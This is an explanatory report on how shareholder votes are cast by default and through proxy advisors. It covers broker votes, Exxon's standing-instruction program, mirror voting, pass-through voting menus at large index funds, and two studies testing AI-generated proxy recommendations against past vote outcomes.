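Glass Lewis has ended the advice and removed the notices. Companies can still pay to use its models for assessing share-based pay and comparing pay with performance, but its staff no longer recommend what to do with the results. This removes the conflict of advising on a plan and then rating it, although companies can still pay to learn more about how Glass Lewis will judge them.

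Companies also pay Glass Lewis for its reports, and a company that buys one can have its reply sent to investors. About 190 companies and other parties did so in 2025. One was the mining company AngloGold Ashanti, which replied after Glass Lewis opposed electing its finance chief to the board. Glass Lewis sent the reply to investors but kept its recommendation. Glass Lewis chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how the firm usually treats paying companies.

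ISS has kept its consulting business. *Proxy Advisors* (Ervine, 2026) reported in April 2026 that ISS-Corporate was still part of the ISS group and served more than 1,400 companies. ISS-Corporate (2026) still advertises "expert advisory services" as well as software. In August 2026, the Justice Department cited this consulting when it withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge ISS under antitrust law. It had written the letter on the understanding that ISS would advise only on voting and corporate governance.

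## What has happened to votes that nobody actively casts

Proxy advisors' conflicts of interest affect investors who follow their advice, but many shareholders neither take advice nor vote. By the figures that Copland and colleagues cite, about 21 of every 100 shares in US public companies belong to individuals who don't vote them. The default vote is the rule that determines what happens to a share when its owner gives no instruction for a meeting.

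Suppose a company has 100 shares and its board supports a proposal that needs a majority of the votes cast. Holders of 39 shares vote for it, holders of 40 vote against it, and holders of the other 21 don't vote. The board loses by one vote. The table shows what happens if a default applies to seven of those 21 shares.

| Default for seven silent shares | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
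| They stay out of the count | 39 | 40 | Board loses |
| They vote with the board | 46 | 40 | Board wins |
| They mirror the other votes | 42.5 | 43.5 | Board loses |

The seven owners did nothing in any of the three cases. Under the second default, two silent shares would have been enough for the board to win. Under mirror voting, the seven shares split in the ratio 39 to 40, so the losing side loses no matter how many silent shares follow the rule.

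### Brokers who voted for their customers

Individuals usually hold their shares through a broker, and the company deals with the broker as the registered holder. Posner's *NYSE files proposal with SEC to eliminate discretionary broker votes for director* explains that the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 452 lets a broker vote a customer's shares on "routine" proposals if the customer hasn't sent instructions by ten days before the meeting. The rule binds the exchange's member brokers, so it generally affects companies listed elsewhere too.

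"Routine" matters used to include uncontested director elections. According to NYSE's *Application of Rule 452 to Certain Types of Corporate Governance Proxy Proposals* (2012), the exchange had also let brokers vote on certain governance proposals when management supported them. Management's position therefore helped determine whether brokers could vote shares whose owners had given no instructions.

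When brokers did vote uninstructed shares, they historically supported management, according to CFA Institute (2012). During a campaign against directors at Disney, some candidates apparently won a majority only because brokers voted uninstructed shares for them, according to The Race to the Bottom's *NYSE Rule 452 and the Problems of Uninstructed Shares (Part 2)*. The brokers had no economic interest in these shares, and the owners had expressed no view on the directors.

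Regulators took most of this power away in stages. In 2006, the exchange proposed to end broker votes in director elections, and the SEC approved a ban for uncontested elections in 2009. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended broker votes on executive pay, including say on pay. In January 2012, the exchange stopped treating management-backed governance proposals as routine. Troutman's *NYSE Narrows Broker Discretionary Voting* includes among these proposals de-staggering the board, which means electing all directors every year instead of a few at a time. Such reforms give shareholders more power over directors, so the 2012 change also took votes away from some proposals that favored shareholders.

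Brokers can still vote on the choice of auditor, which helps companies reach a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be present for a valid meeting. ExxonMobil's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 479.6 million "broker non-votes" in the votes on directors and executive pay at the company's May 2026 annual meeting. These are shares that a broker brought to the meeting but could not vote on that item. The report lists none in the auditor vote, because brokers had voted those shares.

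The same filing implies that at least 336 million of the 479.6 million uninstructed shares, or 70%, supported management. Only 143 million shares voted against the auditor or abstained, and this minimum assumes that all of them were uninstructed. The true figure is probably higher, since some customers who sent instructions will have opposed the auditor.

### Exxon's standing instruction

Holders of almost a quarter of Exxon's shares cast no vote on directors at that meeting, even after the company had started a program to get more individual shareholders to vote (Jones Day, *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program*). A shareholder who joins tells Exxon once to vote her shares as the board recommends at every future meeting.

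GableGotwals (2025) describes two versions of the instruction. One covers all matters, and the other excludes contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or divestiture that legally requires shareholder approval. Neither lets a participant give a standing instruction to oppose the board on anything.

SEC rules normally limit a proxy to the next meeting, so Exxon asked the agency's staff whether they would object to its retail voting program. On September 15, 2025, the staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement action. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the features on which the staff relied. The program is open only to retail investors, who must opt in, get an annual reminder, can opt out, and can override their instruction for any upcoming meeting. *SEC Gives Green Light to ExxonMobil's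 Retail Voting Program* (Lyman, Erekson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the reply rests on the facts Exxon presented. The reply covers only the staff's enforcement recommendation, so a court could still find the program unlawful.

Participants can opt out for free. However, according to Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025), a company may stop them from opting out for a coming meeting once it has filed its final proxy statement, the document that sets out the agenda. Participants can still override the instruction by sending an ordinary proxy card.

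Levine (2026), in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, quotes the law professor Christina Sautter as saying that Exxon's program votes participants' shares on or about the day the company files its proxy statement, before any shareholder has seen the agenda. A pre-populated ballot at least reflects a proxy advisor's reading of the filing. A participant who disagrees with the board has to notice the meeting, read the agenda and send a second vote to cancel the first.

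Bloomberg Law's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter 'Self-Interested' Voting Program* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 shareholders with more than 3% of Exxon's shares had enrolled by March 1, 2026. They average roughly 1,200 shares each, so many of them have a considerable amount of money in the company.

The program's 3% of shares did not change any result in May 2026. The closest vote was on moving Exxon's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, which won 71.2% of the votes cast and would still have won about 70% without the program's votes. The program could decide a closer vote, like the one in the example, and enrollment may grow.

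### One option or several

Levine, the New York City comptroller, criticizes the program for offering an easier way to vote only to people who agree to support the board. He calls this robo-voting and objects that enrollment continues indefinitely unless the shareholder acts. On behalf of the city's police pension fund, his office put a proposal on Exxon's 2026 ballot asking for several independent options, which might include following an outside adviser who shares the shareholder's goals. PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation* reproduces the request, under which the program should not "inordinately advantage" the board's recommendations.

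Exxon replied that its board could not offer options that went against its own recommendations without breaching state law and its fiduciary duties. This is unconvincing. As Levine points out, a company's ordinary proxy card carries the board's recommendations and still has a box for voting against them. He also notes that Exxon did not try to exclude the proposal as illegal, although SEC rules let a company do that.

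Levine's argument is weaker when he links the program to the move to Texas. ExxonMobil denied any connection in its *Comment on New York City Comptroller's Politically Motivated Attempt to Mislead Shareholders* (2026). The Texas vote was also too one-sided for the program to have changed the result.

Shareholders rejected Levine's proposal, which won 23.5% of the votes cast. The program's own votes would have gone against it, because the board opposed it. Removing 3% of all shares from the board's side would have raised support only to about 24.6%, so the program's votes didn't decide the outcome.

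Two pension funds have sued Exxon over the program. City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System (2025) accuses Exxon of deliberately impairing public shareholders' voting rights and asks a court to dismantle the program. The second fund, in Boca Raton, argues that the program creates "sticky" votes that entrench the board, and that voters should at least know who the candidates are before they vote. Both cases were pending in spring 2026, according to Levine's letter and *Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, a page by BFA, the second fund's lawyers.

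The program has a better claim to represent its participants than the old broker votes had to represent customers, because participants signed up and an annual reminder gives them a chance to reconsider. But Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* warns that many will stop following the company and may not know what is on later agendas. Someone who joined because she trusted the board on routine matters might then support it in a dispute she never heard about.

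### Copying the other shareholders

Mirror voting splits silent or passive shares in the same proportions as the other votes. If 60% of the other votes favor a proposal, 60% of the mirrored shares do too. The INDEX Act would make large index funds vote this way with the shares of investors who send no instructions.

Hu also recalculated past votes under mirroring and abstention. In the June 2026 version of the study, mirroring by index funds would have changed 12 of 644,954 outcomes, and abstention by the funds would have changed 1,996. Voting retail shares with management, as Exxon's program does, would have changed 1,439, but this calculation applies the rule to retail shares generally, not just to those of people who sign up.

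The gap between 12 and 1,996 presumably comes from items that need a majority of the shares present or of all shares, where a missing vote has the same effect as a vote against. When a proposal needs only a majority of the votes cast, a fund that mirrors the other votes and a fund that doesn't vote lead to the same outcome, because neither changes the ratio of votes for to votes against.

All 12 changes came on contentious items where a proxy advisor disagreed with management, and none involved a director election. Ten favored management. That reflects how the other shareholders voted, since the rule itself favors neither side.

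These numbers depend heavily on the method. Hu's revised version reports only that mirroring would have changed less than half a percent of outcomes, and potentially much less. Half a percent of 644,954 is about 3,200, so the figure of 12 deserves little weight. The revised study still finds mirroring less disruptive than copying management or a proxy advisor. It does not show that mirroring improves decisions, because a default that changes few outcomes also preserves any mistakes index funds helped make.

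Mirroring can also give a few voters a lot of power. *Mirroring the Market* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes a hypothetical company with 50 shares held by active investors and 50 by an index fund. If an investor with one share votes for a proposal and no other active investor votes, the fund votes its 50 shares for the proposal too. The proposal then has the support of 51 of the 100 shares, which is a majority of all shares and normally enough for a quorum.

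Turnout at real companies is rarely that low, and Hu found that mirroring didn't change more outcomes when turnout among the other shareholders was low. But the test recounts past votes, so it can't measure whether mirror voting changes how other shareholders behave. Lund and Talley (2026) argue in *House of Mirrors* that it can. Suppose index funds hold 25% of a company and mirror everyone else, who all vote. An activist with 9% of the shares then controls 12% of the votes (9 ÷ 0.75), so buying a stake before a contested election becomes more attractive.

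### The Texas proposal

In May 2026, the Texas Stock Exchange filed a plan to apply mirroring to individuals' silent shares. A broker would vote those shares in proportion to the instructions from its other customers who own the same stock. For example, if customers instruct the broker to vote 600 shares for and 400 against, and another 9,000 shares are silent, the broker would vote 5,400 of the silent shares for and 3,600 against. If nobody sends instructions on an item, all the silent shares would count as abstentions.

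This would replace broker discretion at companies with their main listing on the exchange. It would also cover director elections and votes on executive pay, where brokers now can't vote shares whose owners give no instructions. The Texas Stock Exchange argues that proposals currently fail because too many shareholders never respond, which it calls "governance by friction."

Mirror voting has the greatest effect when a proposal needs a majority of all shares, as mergers and charter amendments often do. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which 45 are voted for a merger, 34 against and 21 not at all. The merger has 57% of the votes cast but fails because it has only 45% of all shares. If the 21 unvoted shares are counted in the same proportions as the rest, it gets 57% of all shares and passes. *Texas Stock Exchange Proposes Mandatory "Mirror Voting" for Uninstructed Shares* (2026) quotes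 the law professor Ann Lipton making the point that not voting would no longer count as a "no" in such votes.

In Exxon's vote on the Texas move, 71.2% of the votes cast were in favor, but those votes represented only 53.5% of all shares.

Companies that struggle to reach a majority of all shares would welcome the change, but opponents think it would remove a safeguard. The SEC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) summarizes a New York State pension fund's objection that the plan would get around majority requirements when few shareholders have voted. A securities industry group supports the goal but doubts that brokers could easily carry out the plan.

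The plan also has a legal problem. Federal law requires exchanges to stop brokers from voting on directors, executive pay and other significant matters unless the owner has given instructions. The exchange argues that a broker following a formula exercises no discretion. But the law requires instructions from the owner, and an owner who stays silent hasn't given any. In September 2026, the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve the plan and named this law among the possible grounds for rejecting it.

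### The SEC makes not voting an option

The SEC's supplement to its voting guidance, Release IA-7041 of December 1, 2026, gives investment advisers with passive clients several alternatives to voting every share. Passive clients include index funds and clients whose strategies pick shares by a formula or quantitative system.

Besides not voting at all, the adviser can agree with its client to vote only "abstain" or only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested elections. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the guidance also accepts mirror voting and pass-through voting. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said it was time "to break with the status quo."

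These arrangements require full disclosure and the client's informed consent, which the SEC says can be implicit in some circumstances. When the client is a fund, its board decides how much voting authority the adviser has, so a saver in an index fund may get no say in whether her fund stops voting. If a contract gives the adviser broad discretion but doesn't mention voting, the SEC still treats the adviser as having authority to vote, so advisers who leave such contracts unchanged keep that authority.

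Unlike a share that isn't voted, an abstaining share counts as present for the quorum. The SEC, citing Hu's revised study, says about 3% of meetings would miss their quorum if index funds did not participate. The study's June version estimated one in ten, so this estimate, too, is sensitive to the method. Abstaining makes a proposal harder to pass if passage requires a majority of the shares present. But at Exxon, abstentions do not count as votes cast, so they favor neither side.

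Neither the SEC's answer on not voting nor Almazora's account of the other arrangements mentions AI. Daly had discussed AI in his January speech. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reported his view that advisers may use AI to help them decide but should not let it replace human judgment.

### Who gains, who can see it and who can leave

The defaults differ in which side they help, and also in how easily outsiders can detect them and owners can escape them.

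| Default | Whom it favors | What outsiders can see | How an owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker discretion | Management, in practice | Results combine brokers' votes with customers' votes | Send the broker instructions for the meeting |
| Exxon's program | The board, by design | Exxon reports enrollment but not the program's votes in its results | Opt out, or vote separately at a meeting |
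| Texas mirroring | The side ahead among the broker's customers who vote | The formula is public, and brokers must keep records | Vote or mark "abstain" on every item |
| Index fund mirrors the market | The side ahead among other shareholders | The fund publishes its votes | Sell the fund, or choose another policy if the fund allows it |
| Index fund does not vote | Opponents, if silence counts as "no"; otherwise neither side | The shares are missing from the count | Sell the fund, or choose another policy if the fund allows it |

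Exxon's program is the easiest to leave and the most one-sided. As with a pre-populated ballot, being able to leave protects only owners who pay attention. For the rest, how their shares are voted by default matters more than how easily they can leave.

Broker discretion was a bad default because owners had not chosen it, it tended to help management, and the published results did not separate brokers' votes from their customers' votes. Exxon's 2026 filing shows the number of uninstructed shares only because brokers are allowed to vote them on one item but not on the others.

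Mirroring doesn't inherently favor the board, but the Texas version would make it harder to stay out of a vote. An owner who votes on directors but leaves the merger question blank may have no opinion on the merger. Her broker would still treat her shares as uninstructed on that question and vote them in the same proportions as its other customers' votes. To keep them out, she would have to mark "abstain."

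## What investors did when funds let them choose a voting policy

An index fund investor who dislikes how her fund votes has to sell her shares, unless the manager lets her choose another voting policy. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, now offer that choice in many of their funds. BlackRock opened its program to institutions in January 2022, and the other two followed in 2023. Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan note in *How well do voting choice policies represent investor preferences?* that asset managers face growing political risk because they are suspected of putting their own interests first when they vote. Letting investors choose a policy is one way to address that suspicion.

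### One choice for thousands of ballots

Suppose a fund owns 1 million shares of a company, and investors who hold 2% of the fund have picked a policy that opposes the company's pay plan. The fund then votes 20,000 shares against the plan on their behalf. It leaves out any shares it has lent out, since it can't vote those.

An investor who picks a policy doesn't see the individual ballots. Vanguard (2025) reports that the policies on its menu covered nearly 14,000 items at 1,300 company meetings in the spring 2025 season. The investor can switch policies at any time, and her choice automatically extends to other Vanguard funds she owns when they join the program.

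Vanguard offers five policies. Two are mechanical. The Company Board-Aligned Policy follows the board's recommendation on every item, and the Mirror Voting Policy mirrors the votes cast by the day before the meeting. The other three require judgment. Egan-Jones applies a "Wealth-Focused" policy, which rejects environmental, social and political proposals unless they directly contribute to the company's revenue. Glass Lewis applies an environmental, social and governance (ESG) policy, based on the view that more disclosure on these subjects can reduce a company's risks. The last option is the fund's own policy, which its trustees adopt and which is the default for investors who don't choose one.

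BlackRock and State Street also keep voting for investors who don't choose, but they offer more policies. BlackRock's outside policies all come from proxy advisors: seven from ISS, seven from Glass Lewis and two from Egan-Jones. They include the ISS and Glass Lewis benchmark policies and versions for Catholic investors, union pension funds and investors concerned about climate. Institutions can also bring their own policy or hire an advisor to write one, and clients with separate accounts can decide particular votes themselves. Individuals have had less choice. In a 2024 trial with investors in one S&P 500 fund, BlackRock offered six outside policies.

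By early 2025, State Street Global Advisors offered investors up to 11 outside voting policies, after adding some from Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones. It had also added one from Bowyer Research that only US government bodies could choose.

### Why Vanguard's numbers jumped

In September 2026, Vanguard (2026) announced that 507,000 investors with $151 billion had chosen a policy, up from 82,000 investors with $9 billion a year earlier. Vanguard did not explain the increase. The share of eligible investors who chose a policy rose much less.

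| Season | Eligible investors | Participants | Share of eligible investors | Share of eligible assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% | 1–2% |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 2026 | 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% | 3.8% |

At the 2025 participation rate, about 450,000 of the 22 million eligible investors would have chosen a policy in 2026, so the program's expansion can account for almost nine-tenths of the increase. Vanguard added four large funds around August 2025, then the Vanguard 500 Index Fund and two others, which ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported would double the number of eligible investors to roughly 20 million. It added another 17 funds in February 2026.

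Vanguard counted the 82,000 participants when only $264 billion in assets were eligible, before the four funds joined in August 2025. *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026) describes eligible assets as growing from around $1 trillion to $4 trillion. Comparing the 17-fold rise in participating assets with that growth would therefore overstate investors' enthusiasm.

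The small remaining rise may be due to easier enrollment. In March 2026, people who hold Vanguard funds through other brokers became able to choose a policy on ProxyVote.com, a website where tens of millions of individuals already vote their own shares. BetaNXT (2026), a supplier of software for wealth managers, opened another route in April. Convenience seems to matter. In 2025, Vanguard's own brokerage customers could choose a policy in their accounts, and those who did held about 9% of the eligible assets there. The figure for everyone else works out to about 1.5%, though people who deal directly with Vanguard may also take more interest in what it does.

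Some of the $151 billion follows policies that the savers did not choose. Financial advisers can pick a policy for their clients, and an employer can pick a new one for its retirement plan, whose members still have no say in it. Nearly 80 plan sponsors took part in 2026, and their plans had more than a million members. In 2025, Vanguard reported just over 100,000 members in participating plans.

Participation will probably jump again in 2027, when Vanguard plans to include all its US equity index funds, which hold about $8 trillion. Investors have already picked policies for another $120 billion in funds that have yet to join. Even if nobody else chose a policy, participating assets would rise by 80% to $271 billion, but their share of eligible assets would fall to 3.4%. Vanguard also keeps adding funds in smaller steps, including four more in November 2026 (Sebastian 2026, *Vanguard expands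 shareholder voting service*).

Institutions choose far more often than individuals do. In June 2026, BlackRock clients with $923 billion in assets were using its voting choice program. That was 23% of the $3.96 trillion eligible and about 10% of all BlackRock's index equity assets. This total includes both individuals and institutions, and some of the institutions have their own voting staff. At State Street, more than 60 institutions, holding about 12% of eligible institutional assets, had opted in by early 2025. More than 25,000 investors in its US funds had also opted in, but State Street did not say how many were eligible.

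### Interest in surveys and in practice

In a Vanguard survey, 57% of investors said they were interested in choosing a voting policy, and more than 80% thought it important that managers consider their preferences. About 2% of eligible investors had chosen a policy by the summer of 2025.

Saying yes in a survey takes little effort, and the survey itself tells people that the option exists. Many eligible investors may never have heard of it, and others may know about it but be content with the default. Many of those who do choose pick the fund's own policy, which they would have had anyway, so at least some of those who do nothing probably prefer it too. The low participation rate therefore doesn't show that 98% of investors are indifferent. But a fund can't learn what most of its investors want by offering them a menu of policies, because few investors choose and those who do are not a random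 sample.

### What participants picked

In 2026, weighted by assets, 38% of choices were for the board-aligned policy, 28% for the fund's own policy, 22% for Egan-Jones, 12% for Glass Lewis and 1% for mirror voting. Investors with about $109 billion, or 2.7% of eligible assets, moved their votes away from the default by choosing a policy other than the fund's own.

These results bear on the dispute over Exxon's retail voting program, which offers only a standing instruction to support the board. Voting with the board was the most popular option on Vanguard's menu, but investors holding 62% of participating assets chose other options. Exxon's shareholders may have different views from index fund investors, but this suggests that many people would use other options if a company offered them.

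The popularity of the board-aligned and ESG policies has varied a lot from year to year. The ESG policy's share fell from 45% in 2023 to 12% in 2026, but the mix of funds also changed. One of the three funds in the 2023 program was an ESG fund, and the funds that joined later attract a broader public. Within the ESG fund, the policy's share rose from 73% to 78% over the same period, so the overall drop doesn't necessarily mean that investors have lost interest in environmental and social issues. Since 2025, investors have also had a new alternative, the Egan-Jones policy.

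Weighting by assets also gives wealthy investors more influence on the published percentages. Vanguard wrote in its 2025 report that no more than 35% of participating shareholders selected any one policy, but its figures are shares of assets, not people. Among brokerage customers with less than $100,000 at Vanguard, 40% of participating assets were under the ESG policy and 8% under the Egan-Jones policy. Among those with more than $5 million, the figures were 13% and 30%. If Vanguard had counted people, the ESG policy's share would probably have been well above the 18% reported for that year.

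Choices also varied by age and sex. In 2026, according to Segal, 38.8% of participants under 30 picked the ESG policy, compared with 16.2% of those aged 62 to 80. Women picked it more often than men (25% versus 15%).

### How the policies voted

Few investors are likely to read a policy's guidelines before choosing it, so the name needs to make clear how the policy votes. The table shows how often each policy voted in favor from April to June 2025 at companies in Vanguard's Russell 1000 fund, which tracks an index of large US companies.

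| Policy | Directors | Auditors | Say on pay | Shareholder proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Fund's own policy | 99% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | 98% | 99% | 68% | 37% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 76% | 44% | 56% | 63% |

The two most popular policies produce almost the same votes, except on shareholder proposals. An investor who leaves the fund's own policy because she thinks it is too hard on management will change very few of her votes.

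The Egan-Jones policy might surprise people more. Someone who picks it to keep politics out of business may not expect it to oppose a third of pay plans or to support 37% of shareholder proposals. That is more than the 27.9% support such proposals got from shareholders in general in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). An investor who picks the ESG policy because she worries about climate change must also accept its position on auditors, which is to vote against more than half of them. Vanguard warns that votes under the three policies that involve judgment may differ from what an investor expected.

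So far, the choices have hardly affected results. If the policies had produced the same votes in 2026 as they did in this fund in 2025, participants' shares would have given the average pay plan about 88% support, compared with 98% under the fund's own policy. Because participants hold only 3.8% of eligible assets, the funds' overall support would have fallen by about 0.4 percentage points, which could decide only an extremely close vote.

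### How individuals vote their own shares

Many individuals also own shares directly and can vote on each item, so their ballots show what they want without limiting them to a fund's list of voting policies. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2019) covers nearly all such votes in the United States from 2015 to 2017. People voted more often when they owned more shares or had more to gain from winning, and less often when voting took more effort. Some voted even though their few shares had practically no chance of affecting the result, which suggests they find voting worthwhile in itself.

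*Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* reports that individual investors who voted punished the managers of companies that had performed badly, and that those who voted against management were more likely to sell their shares afterward. The board-aligned policy, by contrast, supports the board however badly the company performs. Investors who pick it may be more trusting than the average individual voter, or they may not have thought about how it votes after a bad year.

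Zytnick's *Do Mutual Funds Represent Individual Investors?* (2024) compared individuals' votes on their own shares with the votes of the funds they owned. It found no relation between them, except among people with strong views who had bought small ESG funds. If investors generally chose funds that shared their views, those who supported climate proposals, for example, would tend to own funds that did too. Zytnick attributes the result partly to limited attention, since investors notice obvious features such as "ESG" in a fund's name but not subtler differences in how funds vote.

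This is a good argument for giving investors some say, because they evidently don't get it by choosing a fund. It also casts doubt on menus, because investors who notice only obvious features will probably choose a policy by its name too. The Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis voting records show how little a policy's name can reveal about the way its votes are cast.

People who vote their own shares are also a self-selected group, so their preferences may differ from those of the millions who don't vote. Neither voting records nor menu choices show whether an investor who has never returned a ballot would side with the board after an hour's thought.

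### Asking a sample of investors instead

The economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart and the political theorist Hélène Landemore propose investor assemblies as an alternative. A fund would select investors at random, much as a court selects a jury. These investors would hear from experts, discuss the issues and advise the fund on how to vote on behalf of all its investors.

An assembly addresses the low participation that limits pass-through voting. An investor who owns a millionth of a fund has little reason to study executive pay, but has more reason as one of 150 assembly members with real influence on how the whole fund votes. If 150 investors are chosen at random and each answers yes or no, the result will usually be within about 8 percentage points of what all the fund's investors would say after the same discussions. The 507,000 people who used Vanguard's menu can't provide a comparable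 estimate because they selected themselves.

That calculation holds only if the people invited come. If only one in 20 accepts, the assembly may be no more representative than the menu's users, although the organizers can partly correct for this by balancing members' age, sex and wealth. Whoever picks the experts and words the questions will also have a lot of influence, and if that is the fund manager, critics will suspect it of steering the result.

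The assembly also has to decide whether to count investors equally or weight their votes by the money they invested. The choice could change the outcome, because small investors in Vanguard's data favor the ESG policy much more than large ones do. One vote per person would treat a fund's investors like citizens, whereas company law generally gives more votes to those who own more shares. An investor who is outvoted in the assembly can only sell, while pass-through voting lets her choose a different policy for her share of the votes. But the assembly keeps the fund's votes together, which avoids the loss of information that can occur in theory when investors with strong views take their votes back from a better-informed manager.

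An assembly could not go through 14,000 ballot items, so it would have to set general principles. Someone would then have to read the filings and apply those principles to each company. A large manager has staff for this, but a small one would probably give the principles to a proxy advisor as a custom policy.

### What happens to the reliance on proxy advisors

Pass-through voting has so far moved some votes toward proxy advisors. In 2026, 34% of participating assets at Vanguard, or about $51 billion, were under the Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis policies. Without the program, Vanguard's funds would have voted those shares under their own policies. BlackRock follows no advisor's recommendations in its own voting, so its clients also move votes toward advisors when they choose from the 16 advisor-supplied policies it offers. One of these, ISS's board-aligned policy, leaves the decision to company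 boards. State Street Global Advisors provides its outside policies through ISS.

The amounts are still small. The $51 billion is about 1.3% of Vanguard's eligible assets, and BlackRock still applies its own voting policies to more than three-quarters of its clients' public equity assets. The SEC's December 2026 guidance may lead more managers to offer pass-through voting.

The investors who use these policies also don't all follow the same advice. The Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis policies that Vanguard offers differ on many items, so their mistakes should cancel out more often than if everyone followed the ISS benchmark. BlackRock's menu, however, includes that benchmark. A pension fund that picks it adds its votes to those of the funds that already robo-vote with ISS, even though it chose the policy deliberately.

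In one way, a menu of voting policies gives investors less control than a fund manager has when robo-voting. If a company publishes a convincing reply to the manager's proxy advisor, the manager can reopen the pre-populated ballot. A Vanguard investor can only switch policies, which would change her votes on every other item too, and she is unlikely to hear about the reply.

A longer menu wouldn't necessarily reduce reliance on proxy advisors, because someone has to research thousands of companies for each policy, and the advisors already do that work. Vanguard's board-aligned and mirror policies avoid this research by copying other people's decisions. The remaining policies rely on the judgment of the manager or one of two proxy advisors, so an investor who trusts none of the three can't choose a policy based on anyone else's research.

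## AI recommendations tested against past shareholder votes

AI could do some of the proxy advisors' research more cheaply, and two studies tested how good its advice would be on past shareholder votes. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, built a value-predicting agent, which aims for the higher share price. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, built a policy-applying agent, which follows ISS's published guidelines.

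### Forecasting the share price twice

The value-predicting agent is a statistical model that does not use the text of the proposals. Its inputs are whether management or a shareholder put the proposal forward, which of seven topics it belongs to, and eleven facts about the company, such as its size, profitability, debt and environmental score. From these it forecasts the abnormal return over the three days around the vote if the proposal passes and if it fails. If the forecasts are −0.8% for passing and +0.3% for failing, it recommends voting against.

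A proposal either passes or fails, so Bakker and colleagues trained one version of the model on proposals that had passed and another on proposals that had failed. They did this with three kinds of algorithm, retraining every year on earlier votes only. They then used the forecasts for 2015 to 2019 to train another model to combine the three algorithms' forecasts, and tested the combined forecasts on votes from 2020 to 2024.

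The study used only votes that ended within 20 percentage points of the majority needed. When everyone knows how a vote will end, the share price already reflects the result and doesn't react to it. If chance decides the closest votes, a regression discontinuity at the threshold should also show what the result itself did to the share price. Few votes end within 20 points of the threshold, so the study could use only 4,270 of the more than 200,000 proposals in the database, or about 2%. Of those, 2,053 fell in the test period.

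### Where the one-point gain comes from

Across six versions of the test, the abnormal return was on average about 1 percentage point higher when the outcome matched the AI's recommendation than when it didn't. The table shows three of the six versions.

| Distance from the threshold | Votes | Return when the outcome matched the AI | Return when it did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 816 | +0.19% | −0.56% | 0.76 points |
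| Within 5 points | 388 | +0.03% | −0.94% | 0.97 points |
| Within 2.5 points | 181 | +0.66% | −0.86% | 1.51 points |

The difference was smallest, 0.47 points, when the test included all 2,053 votes and adjusted for company and proposal characteristics.

Share prices hardly moved when the outcome matched the AI's recommendation, so most of the gain comes from price falls when it didn't. The AI recommended "Against" on 78% of proposals. The study's figures imply that about 86% of the mismatches were proposals that passed after the AI recommended "Against".

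An investor who opposed every proposal might therefore have done nearly as well as the AI, a comparison Bakker and colleagues don't make. Babenko, Choi and Sen (2022), in *Management (of) Proposals*, give some reason to think that opposing all of management's proposals would have worked. In their data for 2003 to 2015, the abnormal return was 5.3% when a management proposal narrowly failed and slightly negative when one narrowly passed.

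Cuñat and Gine found in *The Vote Is Cast* that passing a shareholder governance proposal brought an abnormal return of 1.3% on the day of the vote, but the AI supported only 12% of shareholder proposals. Either these proposals have become less valuable since that study, or the AI's recommendations don't reflect some of their value.

Bakker and colleagues argue that their AI gives less uniform advice than the proxy advisors because its recommendations depend more on the company's finances than on the topic. But none of the model's inputs describe the nominee, so if two nominees at the same company meeting are in close elections, it has to support both or oppose both. Overall, it opposed about 68% of directors in close elections and 75% of pay plans in close votes.

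### How often outcomes matched each source of advice

Vote outcomes matched the AI's recommendations 53% of the time, Glass Lewis's 50% of the time and ISS's 28%. Bakker and colleagues suggest that shareholders are therefore better than the advisors at recognizing proposals that raise a company's value.

The AI's recommendations matched shareholder vote outcomes about as often as they would by chance. Among management proposals, the AI backed 29% and shareholders passed 87%. If the recommendations were unrelated to the outcomes, the two would still agree about 34% of the time (0.29 × 0.87 + 0.71 × 0.13), and they actually agreed 34.7% of the time. For shareholder proposals, the same calculation gives 76%, and the actual figure was 77.8%.

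ISS's 28% is low largely because the sample includes only close votes. A pay plan that ISS supports usually wins easily, so it is usually left out. The management proposals in the sample are mostly ones that ISS opposed and that passed anyway, and the shareholder proposals are mostly ones that ISS supported and that failed anyway. ISS backed only 20% of these management proposals and 91% of the shareholder proposals. The 28% therefore doesn't measure how often investors follow ISS, or whether they are right to.

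### Share prices as a measure of a good vote

A share price reacts only to the part of a result that investors didn't expect. Suppose a proposal would lower a company's value by 5% and investors think it has an 80% chance of passing. The price has already fallen by 4% before the meeting, so it falls by only about one more point if the proposal passes and recovers by about four if it fails. The direction of the reaction shows whether investors like the result, but its size depends on how surprised they are. The reaction may also reflect other items on the ballot, since most meetings have several, or other company news from the same day. When Bakker and colleagues excluded meetings where some close votes matched the AI's recommendations and others didn't, the gain rose slightly, to about 1.2 points.

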